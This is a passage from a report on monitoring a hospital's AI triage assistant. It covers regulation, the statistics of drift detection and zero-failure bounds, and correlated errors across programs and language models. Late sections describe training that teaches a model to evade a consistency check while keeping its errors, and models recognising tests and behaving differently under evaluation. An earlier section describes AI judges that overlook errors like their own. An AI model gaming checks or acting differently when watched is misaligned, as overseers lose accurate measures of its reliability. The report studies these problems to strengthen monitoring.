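Rao and colleagues drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, whether anyone had established performance baselines, and how acting on a monitor's results affects later attempts to detect drift. They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. Many systems lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and some declines become visible only after long and costly tracking.

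The report documents practitioners' concerns but does not measure how common each problem is. For drift and missing labels, it relies partly on Dolin and colleagues' paper, so the two sources are not independent evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a research review, also found little direct evidence on live monitoring. It calls for defined responses when monitoring finds a problem.

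### Legal duties to monitor

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

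Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the duty is unlikely to have much effect before the new dates. EU medical-device law has its own surveillance duties, which already apply.

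In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree on a change control plan with the FDA in advance. It can then make the changes the plan covers, which could include retraining, without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the FDA's August 2025 guidance on these plans as nonbinding. Separate draft guidance from January 2025 covers monitoring after deployment, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to finalise it.

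Neither US nor European authorities specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore have to choose their own tests, tolerances and false-alarm rates.

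## What do quiet monitors and agreeing components guarantee?

Suppose the hospital has chosen its tests, tolerances and false-alarm rates, and three months pass with no alarms and no contradictions between the triage assistant's components. How much this should reassure the hospital depends on which checks found no problems.

| Kind of check | What it guarantees | Assumptions | What it leaves open |
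|---|---|---|---|
| Test of risk against a baseline | The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ | True labels, bounded loss, independent cases | How long a harmful shift lasts before an alarm, if one comes |
| CUSUM and other restarting detectors | False alarms come no more often than a stated average | True labels; usually independent cases; CUSUM also needs both distributions | Changes smaller than those the detector was built for |
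| Input tests | A stated false-alarm rate while the inputs stay the same | Random samples from both periods, and a threshold that fits their size | Whether accuracy has fallen; changes in the correct answers alone |
| Label-free estimates of accuracy | Nothing without an assumption about the shift | The old link between inputs, confidence and errors still holds | Faults that leave inputs and predictions unchanged |
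| AI judge corrected with true labels | The same false-alarm limit as a test with labels | A random sample of labelled cases, and one version of the judge for all cases | Detection delay; changes between rounds of labelling |
| Outside tests of a hosted model | A stated false-alarm rate while the model stays the same | Server noise similar in both periods | Whether a change did harm; faults outside the API |
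| Consistency check on one model | A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong | Correct logical links between the questions | Which answer is wrong; errors that fit together |
| Comparison of components | A conflict proves at least one error; 2t + 1 units with enough cross-tests can locate t faults | Correct translation and alignment; at most t faults | Shared errors |
| Count of failures | No failures in n cases puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Independent cases from one mix; someone notices every failure | Rare and new situations |

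### What silence is worth

The false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test limits how often the hospital investigates when there is no fault. It doesn't limit how often the test misses a real fault, so even a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

The value of silence depends on the test's power. Let π be the probability of a harmful shift before the test, and α the chance of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule,

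P( harmful shift | no alarm ) = π(1 − power) / [ π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − α) ]

Suppose π is 20% and α is 5%. In the first section's example, a test with 200 labelled cases had a power of about 36% to detect a rise in the error rate to 16%. If that test raises no alarm, the probability of such a shift falls only from 20% to 14%. With 1,000 cases, the power is 86% and the probability falls to 3.6%. The unplugged monitor leaves the probability at 20%. A hospital that reports "no alarms this quarter" should therefore also report how large a rise in the error rate its monitor would probably have detected.

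### No failures in 3,000 cases

Suppose the assistant has handled 3,000 patients without once advising the hospital to send home someone with a brain bleed. If its true failure rate per patient is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

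With no failures in 3,000 cases, p is 0.1%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. While the count stays at zero, it can recalculate the bound every day without correcting for repeated checks, because the bound can be wrong on any of those days only if the assistant has already had a failure-free run with a probability of at most 5%. A single failure in 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

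The bound applies only to the mix of patients in those 3,000 cases. If only 30 of them had a brain bleed, the assistant could still miss up to 9.5% of bleeds, by the same formula with n = 30. The sample has a 74% chance of containing no patients of a type that makes up one in 10,000 arrivals, and it cannot contain a type that first arrives next winter. The assistant could fail on every patient of a type missing from the sample.

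Dependence between cases also weakens the bound. If the 3,000 cases come in 300 groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, the hospital has only 300 independent results, and the bound rises to 1%. The calculation also counts unnoticed failures as successes, and some labels that could reveal failures never arrive.

### What agreement is worth

Two components answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. Let e be the error rate of each, ρ the correlation between their errors, and b the share of questions on which both are wrong. The correlation is defined as (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)), which gives

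b = e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

Both are right on a share 1 − 2e + b, and they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

accuracy when they agree = (1 − 2e + b) / (1 − 2e + 2b)

Disagreement exposes one component's error only when the other is right:

share of one component's errors exposed = 1 − b/e = (1 − e)(1 − ρ)

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
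| Both right | 81% | 86.4% |
| They disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 81 / 82 = 98.8% | 86.4 / 92.8 = 93.1% |
| Share of one component's errors exposed | 90% | 36% |

When the components' errors are correlated, agreement raises the hospital's confidence only from 90% to 93.1%, and nearly two-thirds of each component's errors cause no conflict. The correlated pair also disagrees less than half as often as a pair with independent errors, so a hospital that judged its system by the number of conflicts would prefer the worse pair.

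### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs, and the researchers compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

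Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software researcher's blog, gives 127 as the number of inputs on which two or more programs would be expected to fail if their failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

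About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so separating the students had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

The worst program failed on 9,656 inputs, or nearly 1%. A program with that failure rate has a 14% chance of passing 200 tests. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, under which 200 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%.

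Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the student programmers' casual methods and too little testing. They expected a stricter process to remove most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment, where only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults found before acceptance. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They found no evidence that the rival experiment had tested for such shared failures.

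They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics and reached the same conclusion. This is their strongest evidence, because the programmers followed a process close to the one the critics recommended.

Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for one program and about 40 for a vote of three, and they did not conclude that voting is useless. From the published failure counts, one can calculate that a vote of three independent programs would have averaged about 1. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate more than thirtyfold.

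Why would people who never communicate fail together? In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough. Let θ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a given input. It varies from input to input, with an average of e. Then

P( both fail ) = E[θ²] = e² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose two separately built models are each wrong for 55% of the hardest tenth of patients and 5% of the rest, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model has an overall error rate of 10%, so both would be wrong for 1% of patients if their errors were independent overall. Instead, both are wrong for 3.25%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

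In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failing programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

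Voting again helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst three-program vote failed on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not the ones that programs shared. Using different agent systems did not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

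### Shared errors across language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for some models coming from the same company.

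Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend and also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. If the hospital's judge resembles the language model in the triage assistant, it will tend to overlook that model's mistakes.

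Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation φ, their votes carry about as much information as

n = k / ( 1 + (k − 1)φ )

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

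Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed on, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes.

The hospital cannot work out from pairwise correlations how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three components are each wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and each pair shares 4 errors. If those are the same 4 cases for every pair, all three components agree on 4 wrong answers. But each pair could instead share a different 4, and then the third component would give a different answer every time.

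*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the effect in 67 models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones of mid-2026. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would inflate it by making every model look wrong.

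Majority voting and checking for disagreement can give quite different results on the same answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would have missed very few shared errors, but would also have gone off on many questions that the majority got right. This fits the *ExComm* finding that most errors by one agent conflicted with another agent's notes.

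Choosing models from different companies is a common remedy for shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models from five families, using truth probes on each model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the share rose slightly. The individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may help more than a less similar one. Across all pairs, disagreement exposed about 40% of the better probe's errors, close to the 36% in the worked example.

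Agreement among one model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 was less consistent but about as accurate. Newer models do much better on such questions, but repetition still measures only how consistently a model gives an answer.

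### Does coherence make truth likelier?

Coherentist philosophers hold that beliefs gain justification by fitting together. Many of them treat coherence as a sign of truth rather than its definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. In 1946 C. I. Lewis defended this idea with the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each witness deserves little trust, but their agreement would be unlikely if the story were false.

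Let h be the probability of a claim before anyone reports it. Suppose each of two sources reports the claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. If the sources are independent given the facts, then

P( claim | both report it ) = h p² / ( h p² + (1 − h) q² )

Suppose 5% of patients like the woman with the head injury take warfarin. A letter and a pharmacy record each list it for 90% of those who do and, wrongly, for 10% of those who don't. If one source lists warfarin, the probability that she takes it rises from 5% to 32%. If both list it and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 81%. If the pharmacy copied the letter, it stays at 32%. If each source lists warfarin equally often whether or not the patient takes it, the probability stays at 5% however many sources agree.

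In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson argues that agreement among sources supports a claim only if the sources are independent enough and each has some credibility of its own. Coherence can strengthen existing evidence, but it can't create evidence from sources that have none.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann raised a further difficulty in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They asked whether, with both conditions met, sets of beliefs can be scored so that the more coherent set is always more probable, other things being equal. Suppose the hospital compares two sets of three claims, each claim reported by a different source. For each set, the table gives the probability, before the reports, that a given number of the claims are false.

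| Claims that are false | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 0% | 70% |
| All three | 60% | 0% |

If r = q/p, and a₀ to a₃ are the four probabilities in a column, then

P( all three true | all three reported ) = a₀ / ( a₀ + a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³ )

Set B is more likely to be true than set A when the sources are good (79% to 77% at r = 0.1), but less likely when they are poor (27% to 31% at r = 0.5). A coherence score calculated from the table alone ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann proved that no such score can always rank sets correctly, and Olsson proved a similar result for sources of uncertain reliability.

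A contradiction is still proof of an error. But the hospital can't calculate the probability that the answers are right from a low incoherence score unless it knows how reliable the sources are and how much they depend on each other.

Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecasts are perfectly coherent because they come from a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one absurd outcome. A pneumonia model that gives every patient a 0% chance of pneumonia is just as coherent, since it also gives "no pneumonia" 100% and "pneumonia and needs a bed" 0%, but it misses every case. Although coherence and accuracy rose together across the language models tested, making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate.

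### When a check becomes a training target

A contradiction is useful evidence partly because nobody has trained the model to avoid it. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of opposite claims and accepts the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 it also accepts the true claim, so a consistency check catches the error. Developers then train the model to accept exactly one claim in each pair. If it chooses at random in those 6 pairs and gets 3 right, it still makes 7 errors, but the check no longer catches any of them, so anyone using the check to measure accuracy would conclude that the model makes no errors.

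Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in errors that two models share. If both models accept "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also its opposite, the contradiction proves, without any labels, that they share an error. But their answers look exactly like correct ones if both accept only the false claim.

Contradictions revealed at least 71% of the shared errors in the models' own yes-or-no answers on every dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, which pushes them towards consistent answers, the figure was 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets. The probes made fewer shared errors overall, but the remaining ones were harder to detect. Training explains only part of the gap, because the models also tended to say yes to everything, which produces contradictions. After correction for that tendency, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in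 the models' answers. On the same three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Where the figure was 37%, contradictions could prove at most 11 percentage points of it.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. If an engineer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest contradictions, that prompt may produce more accurate answers, or it may only produce errors that the check misses. In an extreme case, Dragonevskiy's small models became coherent by giving answers that contained no information.

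The hospital can protect a check by hiding some of its questions from everyone who trains or tunes the assistant. After each round of training, it should also recalibrate the check on deliberately damaged copies of the assistant. With a few hundred true labels, it could measure whether errors have fallen along with contradictions.

### When models recognise tests

Testing relies on a system treating a test case as it would treat the same case in use. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently under test. A model could do this without intending to deceive. For example, if graded exercises in training had a recognisable format, the model may have learned to take more care whenever it sees that format.

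The zero-failure bound is weaker for ordinary use if the model recognises tests and behaves differently on them. Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 invented cases without a failure, but the model recognises 90% of them as tests and is more careful with those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the bound for ordinary use is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all 3,000, the tests give no bound for ordinary use. The hospital usually can't tell how many tests the model recognised, because the model can give the same correct answer whether or not it recognises a test.

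Many of the checks described earlier use fixed material that a model could learn to recognise, such as stored cases replayed every night or linked questions about one patient. These checks can still reveal that the system has changed, but a steady score may not mean steady performance on real patients. Labels collected afterwards on real cases avoid this problem because the assistant gave its advice in ordinary use, before anyone decided to check it.

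The hospital can also test for a gap directly by slipping invented patients into the assistant's normal work, in the same format and with the same mix of conditions as real ones, and comparing the two error rates. If the assistant is wrong for 10% of the invented patients and 13% of the real ones, the hospital would need about 1,770 labelled cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
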